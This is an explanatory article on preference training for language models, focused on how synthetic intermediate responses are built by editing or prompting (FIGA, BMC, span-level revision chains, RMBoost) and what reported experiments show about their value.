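# Synthetic intermediate responses as training data for preference-based alignment

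## Preference pairs and what they leave out

In preference training, a late stage in making a language model, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt: a preferred response, which a person or program rated higher, and a dispreferred response, rated lower. Several methods add a synthetic third response meant to be better than the dispreferred response and worse than the preferred one, which turns one coarse comparison into two finer ones. The idea has no settled name, and many papers that produce such a response include no check that it lies in the middle.

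Before preference training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it, and then to imitate good answers in supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limits of imitation with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers about it. The paper adds that judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert answers.

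A newer reason comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models. Further imitation of reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model, made the Olmo reasoning model worse. The developers then paired traces from Qwen3 32B with traces from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the contrast, and the 7-billion-parameter version's average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7. The recipe is still in use: *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the same pairs. (There, accuracy at first fell below the fine-tuned starting point. It took a change to settings peculiar to that model's architecture to get a gain.)

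### Where the labels come from

For the prompt "When was the Eiffel Tower finished?", a preference pair might contain the preferred response "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889 for the World's Fair in Paris." and the dispreferred response "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899." A person or an automated system has to decide which response is preferred.

Doing this with human annotators is laborious. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people grade each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and write a sentence or two of justification. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. More than 6,400 people took part, for about 40,000 pairs.

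A judge model, meaning a language model prompted to compare or grade responses, is cheaper. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The resulting dataset, which has the same name, is now a standard source of preference pairs. The labels can only be as good as the judge. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 reaches 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a grader picks the better response, and that it favours its own answers. The Olmo recipe uses no judge and labels the bigger model's response as preferred, on the assumption that it is better.

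### From a label to a training signal

The usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that the annotator picks a given response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the annotator picks each response half the time. The annotator picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

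The older way to use this is to train a reward model, a separate network that estimates $r$, by making it score preferred responses above dispreferred ones. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO. The best possible model for that penalised problem has a known form:

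$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model (the frozen starting model) gives to response $y$. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty for drifting is, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term, $Z(x)$, is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. Nobody needs a separate reward model any more. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and let $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stand for how many times more probable response $y$ has become since training began. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\rho$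 is the implicit reward: at $\beta=0.1$, a response that is now twice as probable has an implicit reward of about 0.07. The DPO loss compares the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

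The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and it shrinks towards 0 as they come to rank it correctly.

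That weight depends on how the model currently ranks the two responses, not on how much better an annotator judged the preferred one to be. At the first step, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. A pair that differs by a typo therefore counts as much as a pair that differs by a dangerous falsehood. The weights spread out later, as the model's own ranking changes. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, likewise observes that DPO treats all pairs equally, whatever the difference in their scores.

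### What a binary label leaves out

Preference pairs most obviously leave out how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training algorithm that uses only "A is better than B" labels can always find the most preferred model it could reach. Any real training run has to trade some prompts off against others, and the order of responses alone doesn't show which prompts should take priority. In one of their DPO runs, 27% of validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

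One might reply that Bradley-Terry recovers the gap from how often people choose each response. In principle it does, if the model is right. But most datasets hold a single comparison per pair, and one can't estimate a frequency from one observation. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the frequencies themselves mislead: nearly everyone would prefer the version without the spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer the version without the harmful medical advice, so both gaps look the same. Their own remedy was to ask people what they would pay to swap one response for the other, on more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on order alone. (Some of that is unsurprising, since it had trained on the very kind of number it then had to predict.)

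Annotators can also grade how much better one response is than the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied each pair's loss by this grade (1 for "slightly better", 3 for "much better") when training a reward model, and the model's RewardBench score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. The grades are therefore useful, but they are also noisy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement started at 0.49 and reached 0.88 only after the team dropped outlying ratings and contested pairs.

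Many open datasets don't include grades. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular datasets and found that some contain only bare pairs. In four of the five, including UltraFeedback, an independent reward model agreed with the label in only 70 to 80% of cases. Reward models also make mistakes, so this isn't a direct count of wrong labels, but that much disagreement casts doubt on the order of the responses, which is all a binary label records.

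The label also doesn't record why a response was preferred. The preferred Eiffel Tower response has the right year, but it is also longer and mentions Paris. A human reader can easily tell that the year earned it the preference, but nothing in the label singles out the year, and the DPO loss contains only one number per response, the sum over all its tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time). D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call this a credit assignment problem, because irrelevant differences between two responses make it harder to learn from comparing them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to how datasets are made. The two responses are usually written independently, so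 their differences are often stylistic.

Recording why annotators preferred a response doesn't seem to be an easy fix. Wang and colleagues trained a judge on their annotators' verdicts and written reasons, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same setup trained on the verdicts alone.

A preference label also doesn't show whether the preferred response is good, and adding a middle response does little to fix this. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset where preferred responses deserve 8 out of 10 and dispreferred ones 6, and a model that already writes at 9. Raising the probability of the preferred responses could make that model worse. Real datasets can resemble this case. About 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model D'Oosterlinck and colleagues were training.

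### Adding a response in the middle

The proposal is to add an intermediate response between the two and train on the finer comparisons. For the Eiffel Tower pair, the intermediate response is "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889." It corrects the year given in the dispreferred response. The preferred response then adds "for the World's Fair in Paris", which makes the answer more complete. A trainer can use two pairs instead of one, or a loss that takes all three responses at once.

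The DPO gradient shows what this buys. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, each conditional on those before it. Where two responses open with the same words, those terms are identical and vanish from the difference. Between the dispreferred and middle responses everything before the year vanishes, and what remains is the year and the full stop. Between the middle and preferred responses the year vanishes as well, leaving the added phrase. In the original pair both changes sit in the same sum under one label. (The cancellation is exact only for a shared opening. After the first difference, even identical words follow a different context.)

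An intermediate response provides less information about the size of the reward gap. Under Bradley-Terry, the gaps between successive responses add up, so if the whole gap is 4, the correction might account for 3 and the extra phrase for 1. The two binary labels would be the same if the split were 1 and 3, so someone still has to score the three responses to find it.

The finer labels also assume that the middle response falls between the other two in quality. No annotator has compared it with either of them, and its rank comes only from how it was constructed. Even in the toy example, the order of the edits matters. Adding the phrase first gives "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899 for the World's Fair in Paris", which is arguably worse than the original response, because Paris held no World's Fair in 1899. UltraFeedback responses average about 305 tokens, and in a text that long, an edit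 can easily fix one thing and damage another.

A more basic objection is that the preferred response in one of the two new pairs is, by design, worse than the original preferred response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the dispreferred ones made little difference. On that evidence, pairing the intermediate response with the dispreferred one gives worse training data than the original pair. *Olmo 3* argues that the contrast between two responses matters more than the quality of either, which would justify accepting a worse preferred response.

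### Three origins of a middle response

Jiang and colleagues give a language model both responses in a pair and ask it to change only the faulty parts of the dispreferred one. In the Eiffel Tower case, the model can take the correct year from the preferred response. But they want the edited response to have all the virtues of the preferred one, which it then replaces in training, so they aren't trying to produce an intermediate response.

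A reviser can instead work from a single response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues have GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to an answer from the model they are training. In one example, the answer counts two Parisian restaurants in a table, and the revision corrects the count to three while keeping the answer's outline. This reviser has to supply the right answer itself. It also isn't given a better response, so its revision is intermediate only if someone adds a better one afterwards.

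Another way to get a middle response is to sample several responses, score them, and keep one whose score falls between the others. UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, so it can be used this way directly. With this method, a judge has at least checked the order. But the responses are no more related to each other than those in an ordinary pair, and the cause of each preference is no clearer.

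These origins also differ in whether the text is on-policy, meaning that the model in training produced it, or off-policy, meaning that another model or a person did. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's own. The paper reports the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs raised that rate by 9.5 points and off-policy pairs by 3.1. For Zephyr-7B, a model with much more left to learn, on-policy pairs raised it by 5.6 points and off-policy pairs by 12.7. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, on-policy pairs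 mostly helped EuroLLM-9B, while off-policy pairs improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all.

Strictly speaking, a response that GPT-4 has edited is off-policy. But if the model in training wrote the original and GPT-4 changed only a small detail, such as one digit in a year, most of the wording is still the model's own. Neither study tested this mixed case.

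## Editing a dispreferred response towards the preferred one

A language model that sees both responses in a pair can rewrite the dispreferred one, adding what it lacks from the preferred one. The usual reason for doing this instead of just training on the preferred response is that the edited text stays close to what the model in training would have written.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 correct wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can read images. Under the small model, the median perplexity was 1.75 for its own answers, 3.29 for the corrected answers, and 8.16 for answers that GPT-5.5 wrote from scratch. By this measure, an edited answer is much less off-policy than one written from scratch.

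If the editor borrows everything that makes the preferred response better, it produces a second preferred response rather than an intermediate one, even if the edited text stays close to the dispreferred original.

### FIGA: name the fault, then repair it

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced FIGA, an early method of this kind, in *Beyond Imitation*. They had Alpaca-7B, a small fine-tuned model, answer prompts from five public datasets that already contained a good response to each prompt. A reward model scored both responses. The team kept a prompt only if Alpaca's response scored below 1, the dataset's response scored above 3, and the gap was more than 3.5.

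ChatGPT then read both responses and classified the main fault in Alpaca's as inaccurate content, missing detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful or off-topic content. Next, it edited the response using a prompt for that fault. For inaccuracy, ChatGPT was instructed to bring in the "accurate and high-quality essence" of the better response and keep the original structure. For missing detail, it could add only material that appeared in one of the two responses. The prompts also specified a low edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. This produced 17,333 edited responses at a cost of about $21.

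On average, the edited responses lie between the other two. The mean reward was −1.07 for Alpaca's responses, 1.78 for the edited ones and 3.94 for the preferred ones, so the edits closed a little over half of the gap. Getting from Alpaca's response to the edited one took about 39 edit operations, compared with 76 to reach the preferred response. Many individual edits could still have made the response worse or overshot the preferred one, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They also weren't trying to build a chain, and their training uses only Alpaca's response and the edited one, leaving out the preferred one.

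The loss acts on the tokens that the editor changed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIGA}}=-\sum_t a_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{m,t}\mid x,y_{m,<t})+\sum_t b_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t}).$$

Here $y_m$ is the edited response, $y_{m,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{m,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The weight $a_t$ is 1 for tokens that the editor added or substituted, and 0 for the rest. The weight $b_t$ is 0.5 for tokens in the dispreferred response that the editor deleted or replaced, and 0 for the rest. If the editor changes "1899" to "1889" in the Eiffel Tower response, training raises the probability of "1889" and lowers that of "1899" half as strongly, while all other words have zero weight.

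Unlike DPO's loss, this one has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a bad token's probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Guo and colleagues therefore penalised only bad tokens that the model gave a probability above about 55%. Their overall score, an average of a reward-model score and six benchmarks, was 31.7 for the original Alpaca and 34.9 after FIGA. When they penalised every bad token, it dropped to 28.1. Removing the penalty lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so most of the benefit came from raising the probability of good tokens.

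When Guo and colleagues used the preferred response itself as the target, instead of the edited version, the score was only 31.1. The edited response was a better training target despite being worse text, which counts against the objection that a middle response is a poor thing to imitate. This isn't a clean test, though, because FIGA works by picking out differences, and two responses from different writers differ so much that the loss has little to pick out.

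FIGA also did badly in another group's experiments. When Jiang and colleagues ran it as a baseline with Llama-2-7B, average accuracy fell from 59.0 to 55.8 on question answering and from 47.6 to 44.6 on maths.

### BMC: weight the edits by the model's confidence

Jiang and colleagues call their method BMC, short for "bridging and modeling correlations". As in FIGA, the editor (here GPT-4) sees both responses, but BMC trains with a modified DPO loss, in which the edited response replaces the preferred one.

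For question answering and maths, the preferred response was the correct answer from the dataset and the dispreferred one came from the model itself. GPT-4 could reply "None" if the model's answer was already good enough, which removed 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the maths pairs. For instruction-following, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and editing all 61,135 of them cost about $876.

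BMC multiplies each token's term in the implicit reward by a weight. Tokens that the two responses share have weight 1, and tokens that differ have weight

$$\lambda_t=1+\min\!\Big(\frac{1}{p_t},\,\delta\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training currently gives to the token, and $\delta$ is a cap, which Jiang and colleagues set between 2 and 3. With a cap of 3, a changed token of probability 0.9 has a weight of about 2.1, and one of probability 0.1 has a weight of 4.

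Giving the most weight to unlikely tokens makes sense in the edited response, because those are the tokens the model has yet to learn. The reason for penalizing unlikely tokens most in the dispreferred response is less obvious. Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage is usually improbable and the later ones much less so. If a response credits the Eiffel Tower to Alexandre Dumas, for example, the mistake begins at "Alexandre" and "Dumas" follows almost automatically, so the first name is the better place to apply the penalty.

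FIGA does the reverse and penalises only the tokens to which the model assigns high probability. When Guo and colleagues tried penalising only the low-probability tokens, their score fell to 29.3. The two findings may still be compatible. DPO's updates shrink once the model ranks a pair correctly, but FIGA's penalty has no such limit, and a limit is most needed when the penalised token is already improbable.

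With Llama-3-8B, BMC reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.0% for DPO on the original pairs. With Qwen2.5-14B, the rate rose from 36.3% to 45.1%. Average accuracy went from 61.3 to 65.1 on question answering and from 48.3 to 49.6 on maths.

Most of this seems to come from the editing. Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs already gave Llama-3-8B 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2, while the new loss on the original pairs gave 17.7%. But the models that trained on edited pairs also wrote answers about a quarter shorter, and for Llama-3-8B the benefit of editing alone depends on the correction for length. The raw win rate slipped from 14.8% to 14.4%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts, slipped from 17.6% to 16.8%. (With Mistral-7B, both rose.)

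The largest gains came from editing the first 20% of the pairs, and editing more than 80% added little. Using an open model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, as the editor worked nearly as well as using GPT-4, with 21.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the editor needs to see the other response, and whether one could instead make the preferred response worse. In the second case, the degraded text becomes the dispreferred response and the preferred response stays unchanged. All the rows below use the BMC loss.

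| Training pairs | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Dispreferred response improved, other response visible | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Dispreferred response improved, other response hidden | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Preferred response degraded, other response visible | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Preferred response degraded, other response hidden | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

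Showing the model the preferred response added 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and less than a point on the other tasks. Degrading the preferred response helped with question answering, helped a little with instruction-following, and did nothing for maths. Jiang and colleagues suspect that language models, which learn to write well, are bad at imitating the subtle errors of a weak response. According to an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers to compare their meanings, the improved responses had a similarity of 0.88 to the preferred responses they were supposed to match, but the degraded ones had a similarity of only 0.73 to the dispreferred responses.

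Jiang and colleagues don't report quality scores for BMC's edited responses, so it's unclear where they fall between the dispreferred and preferred responses in quality. The similarity of 0.88 suggests that many are close to the preferred response, but similarity of meaning is a poor guide to quality. Most embedding models would rate "finished in 1889" and "finished in 1899" as almost identical in meaning, even if only one date is right.

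### Revising one disliked span at a time

FIGA and BMC each make one edited response per pair. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) made a series of edited responses and trained on the neighbouring pairs, which is the clearest example of a chain. Their editor works from a person's complaints about the weaker response, without a better one to refer to. The best response in the chain is produced only when the last complaint is addressed.

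GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about documents from Yelp reviews, news, Wikipedia and AI papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice. In a pilot, three annotators marked what they liked and disliked in 100 answers and explained why. The research team sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy." Four new annotators then read pairs of answers, highlighted passages in both, ticked the reasons that applied, and finally chose the better answer.

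The dataset has 277 annotated responses, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones, about 4.7 disliked spans per response. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on which exact spans to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement over spans as noise, because annotators didn't have to mark every flaw and might well accept complaints they hadn't made themselves.

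For the revisions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received its own response, one annotator's complete feedback and the source document. It had to write a chain of full rewrites, each fixing exactly one disliked span, from left to right. It could change surrounding words only if the text would otherwise stop making sense. An automatic check based on edit distance caught rewrites that changed several places at once, and the team discarded and regenerated those chains. This left 277 chains with 1,303 steps in total.

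They then compared four ways of turning this material into training pairs. A/B preferences are ordinary preference pairs. First edits pair the original response with the version that fixes its first disliked span. First-to-last pairs match the original with the final version. Stepwise pairs use every neighbouring pair in the chain. Because the chains yield more stepwise pairs than any other kind, they also trained on a sample of 277 of them.

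Four people judged 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automated judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final versions | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B preferences | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
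| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| First-to-last pairs | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise pairs, sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise pairs, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Stepwise pairs scored highest with both the human and automated judges. Among the human judges, they led A/B preferences by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. But their lead over first-to-last pairs is 22 points, or about 53% of comparisons, and isn't statistically significant. With equal numbers of pairs, the human judges rated the stepwise model 8 points higher, while the automated judge rated it 15 points lower. The results are good evidence for revising responses to address specific complaints, but very little evidence that the intermediate versions add anything. A single rewrite that fixes everything could provide most of the benefit.

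First edits did worse than the stepwise sample, although both contain 277 one-span corrections. The automated judge found a large gap, but the human judges' ratings are too imprecise to settle the comparison. First edits always correct the earliest disliked span, so the model is never trained to correct later ones. They also did worse than first-to-last pairs, whose preferred response has had all its disliked spans revised. That is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferred response matters most, but it is in tension with FIGA's result.

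The comparison also calls for caution because the model trained on A/B preferences started from the original Llama, while the others started from a version already trained to imitate the final rewrites. This probably made little difference, since imitation alone didn't improve the ratings. The team also chose the best of four losses for each arrangement. For A/B preferences that was DPO, and for the rest it was APO-down, a variant for pairs of very similar responses. Plain DPO on stepwise pairs sometimes wrecked the model. Earlier work had linked such failures to likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the preferred response falls during training.

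Marking spans and choosing a winner took annotators 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds for choosing a winner alone. The extra 9% of time yields about 10.4 training pairs instead of one (the original comparison plus 4.7 edits to each answer), so each pair takes less than a ninth as much annotator time. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against judging the method by the number of pairs, because different kinds of pair may not be equally useful for training. Their results support the warning, since going from 277 stepwise pairs to 1,303 added only 14 points among human judges. Neighbouring pairs from one chain share most of their text, so a model presumably learns much less from five of them than from five pairs on different questions.

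The order within these chains is an assumption, since nobody scored the intermediate versions. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that some may be worse than the starting response, because a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style or purpose. It's a pity they didn't have the annotators, or even a reward model, grade a few dozen chains.

### How the edits go wrong

An editor that is shown the preferred response may simply copy it. Guo and colleagues come close to asking for this when they tell ChatGPT to transfer content from one response to the other. Copying a correct date is harmless, but copying nearly everything recreates the original pair, with its unrelated differences in wording and style.

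More troublingly, a model can copy the right answer without the reasoning that leads to it. Zhang and colleagues had models revise their own wrong answers to visual puzzles using an expert's answer as a guide, and a program checked the results. When the instructions stated the correct answer, more than 56% of the repairs passed on the tasks that the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models could barely do unaided. When the instructions instead supplied only the expert's full response, without saying what the answer should be, the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate was 0.6% for reading clocks and 2.5% for reassembling cut-up pictures. It usually returned its original clock reading unchanged. A 32-billion-parameter model managed 99.5% and 96.8%. Much of the small model's apparent success at repair must have come from copying the stated answer, which a check of the final answer can't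 detect.

A model that copies from reference material can also mention that material in its response. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a study on teaching models to propose research ideas, a model with reference notes in its prompt copied from them freely and referred to them in its output. Such a response would confuse a user who has never seen the notes, and it is useless as training data.

Edits can also fail to fit the text around them. An example revision from CH-Wang and colleagues, about a restaurant review, contains the phrase "topping-ch-chip ratio" and replaces one sentence about toppings with several that make much the same point. Contradictions are harder to spot than garbled words, and editing one span at a time makes them more likely. Suppose a response wrongly totals a $60 bill as $40 and concludes that $50 will cover it. Correcting only the total produces a response in which the bill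 is $60 and $50 is enough. This is arguably worse than the original, which was at least consistent, yet it ranks higher in the chain.

Human review catches some faulty pairs. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to make small edits to a therapy model's replies to autistic children, so that one version in each pair went along with the child's mistake and the other didn't. An expert rejected about 9% of the pairs.

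The same study tested whether the instruction to make small edits matters. Without it, all five training methods produced models that gave in to the child more often. The share of replies that avoided this fell from 86.8% to 84.1% with DPO, and from 92.3% to 87.9% with the study's own loss. However, the test set has only 182 prompts, so these drops amount to five and eight replies. The editor in this study received only one response, so it had no other response to copy from.

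Finally, an edit can change the style without changing the substance. FIGA uses a prompt for this when ChatGPT identifies structure as the main fault. This is reasonable if people prefer the new structure, but if the old response was also wrong, the pair rewards better formatting of the same mistake. Similarity between the two responses doesn't prevent this. As a control, Jiang and colleagues had the model continue the start of the preferred response, producing pairs that shared an opening but had no targeted correction. Training on these pairs gave slightly worse results than training on ordinary pairs, with 15.2% on AlpacaEval 2 compared with 16.0%.

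When a question has a checkable answer, edits can be filtered by whether they reach it. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) starts only from maths responses with a wrong final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrects the faulty steps, sometimes with access to the true answer, and the method keeps an edit only if its final answer is right and no more than 60% of its text is new. An edit that passes can't be purely stylistic, because it has changed a wrong answer to a right one. However, the filter also rejects any response that is better than the original but still reaches a wrong answer.

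## Generating middle responses by prompting, by model strength and in embedding space

The editing methods start with two responses and move one towards the other. A trainer with only a prompt, or a prompt and one response, needs another way to get responses of different quality. One option is to ask a language model for a response that is better or worse than the existing one.

### Asking for a better or a worse response

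Synthetic preference data usually comes from collecting two responses and having a judge model pick the better one. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) choose the label before generating the second response. They sample one response from a language model, decide whether the next should be "more preferred" or "less preferred", and prompt the model to write it accordingly. The prompt includes the first response and a list of aspects to change, such as helpfulness, relevance and coherence. In one example, the model rewrites a summary of a Reddit post to make its coverage and accuracy worse. A judge model can then filter out poor pairs.

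Shen and colleagues argue that judge models often err when they have to weigh several aspects at once, for instance when one response is more complete and the other more accurate. A model instructed to make a response both less complete and less accurate doesn't have to weigh one aspect against the other.

They also offer a mathematical argument. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on real pairs with each pair's loss multiplied by a weight, which for RMBoost is

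$$w=\frac{P(l)\,P(y_2\mid x,y_1,l)}{P^*(l\mid x,y_1,y_2)\,P(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Here $l$ is the chosen label, $P^*(l\mid x,y_1,y_2)$ is the probability that people would give the pair that label, and $P(y_2\mid x)$ is the probability of the second response if the model had answered the prompt directly. The closer $w$ is to 1, the more the synthetic data behaves like real data. Shen and colleagues cancel the two label terms, so that $w$ depends only on how unusual the second response is. They justify this by adding a swapped copy of each pair, which makes both labels equally common. But swapping only balances the labels across the dataset. If a rewrite meant to improve a response makes it worse, $P^*$ for that pair is still close to zero and $w$ is still very large. The derivation therefore assumes that the rewriting works.

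The experiments are more informative. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, wrote the pairs, and the team trained small reward models to predict the preferred response in held-out pairs from three datasets. One of the baselines was RLCD, which writes the two responses separately, using one prompt that asks for a good quality and one that asks for its opposite. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the reward model built on Gemini-Nano-1:

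| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| RMBoost pairs | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Original + judge-labelled pairs | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| Original + RLCD pairs | 64.1 | 88.7 | 76.6 |
| Original + RMBoost pairs | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |
| The same, without named aspects | 63.7 | 88.3 | 75.8 |
| The same, without the judge's filter | 67.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 |

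RMBoost pairs helped when added to the original data but worked poorly as a replacement for it. When the instructions asked only for a "good" or "bad" response instead of naming specific aspects, the whole gain on question answering disappeared. Skipping the filter made little difference, which suggests that most rewrites went in the intended direction, or that the filter's judge missed the ones that didn't.

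RMBoost doesn't consistently beat RLCD. With Gemini-Nano-2 trained on synthetic pairs alone, RLCD was slightly better on all three datasets, and RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens in total. RMBoost also needs a capable model to write the pairs. Adding pairs written by GPT-3.5 to the question-answering data left Gemini-Nano-1 at 63.3%, no better than with the original pairs alone, while adding pairs from GPT-4 raised it to 66.0%.

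RMBoost makes only pairs, but one could extend it to three levels by requesting both a better and a worse version of the same response and using the original as the middle response. If the original came from the model being trained, it would be fully on-policy, unlike the edited middle responses of the previous section.

### Three levels with a human check

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, used prompting to build ranked sets that include responses of intermediate quality. They used MRBench, a benchmark of about 1,600 tutor replies to pupils who have made a mistake in maths. Four annotators compared replies and agreed on what makes one better, in this order: factual accuracy, identifying the mistake, guiding the pupil step by step, addressing the underlying misunderstanding, not giving away the final answer, and clear wording.

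Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote each flawed reply five times. Four versions each improved one aspect (identifying the mistake, guidance, addressing the misunderstanding, or clarity), and the fifth improved all four. The fifth version ranks above the single-improvement versions, which rank above the original. The single-improvement versions are therefore middle responses by construction, though they are not ranked against each other.

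For good replies, Claude did the reverse, writing five versions that were each worse in one aspect, one with factual errors, and one worse in every aspect. The last two rank below everything else, so a good reply with one fault lies between the original and the version that is worse in every aspect. Comparisons with factually wrong or otherwise poor replies produced 52,540 pairs, but Petukhova and Kochmar kept only a random 854 so that these easy cases wouldn't dominate. The final dataset has 11,346 pairs.

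Two annotators then checked 126 and 127 of the pairs and agreed with the intended order in 97% and 92% of cases, respectively. CH-Wang and colleagues' chains lack this sort of evidence. But the sample covered every type of pair, including ones that compared a reply containing a factual error with a good one. Agreement could well be lower for the subtlest comparison, between a reply with one improvement and a reply with four.

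The results also give some support to the idea that writing a worse response is easier than judging which of two is better. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotators on at most 66% of existing MRBench pairs. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because most of those pairs were close in quality, whereas Claude wrote the synthetic pairs to differ.

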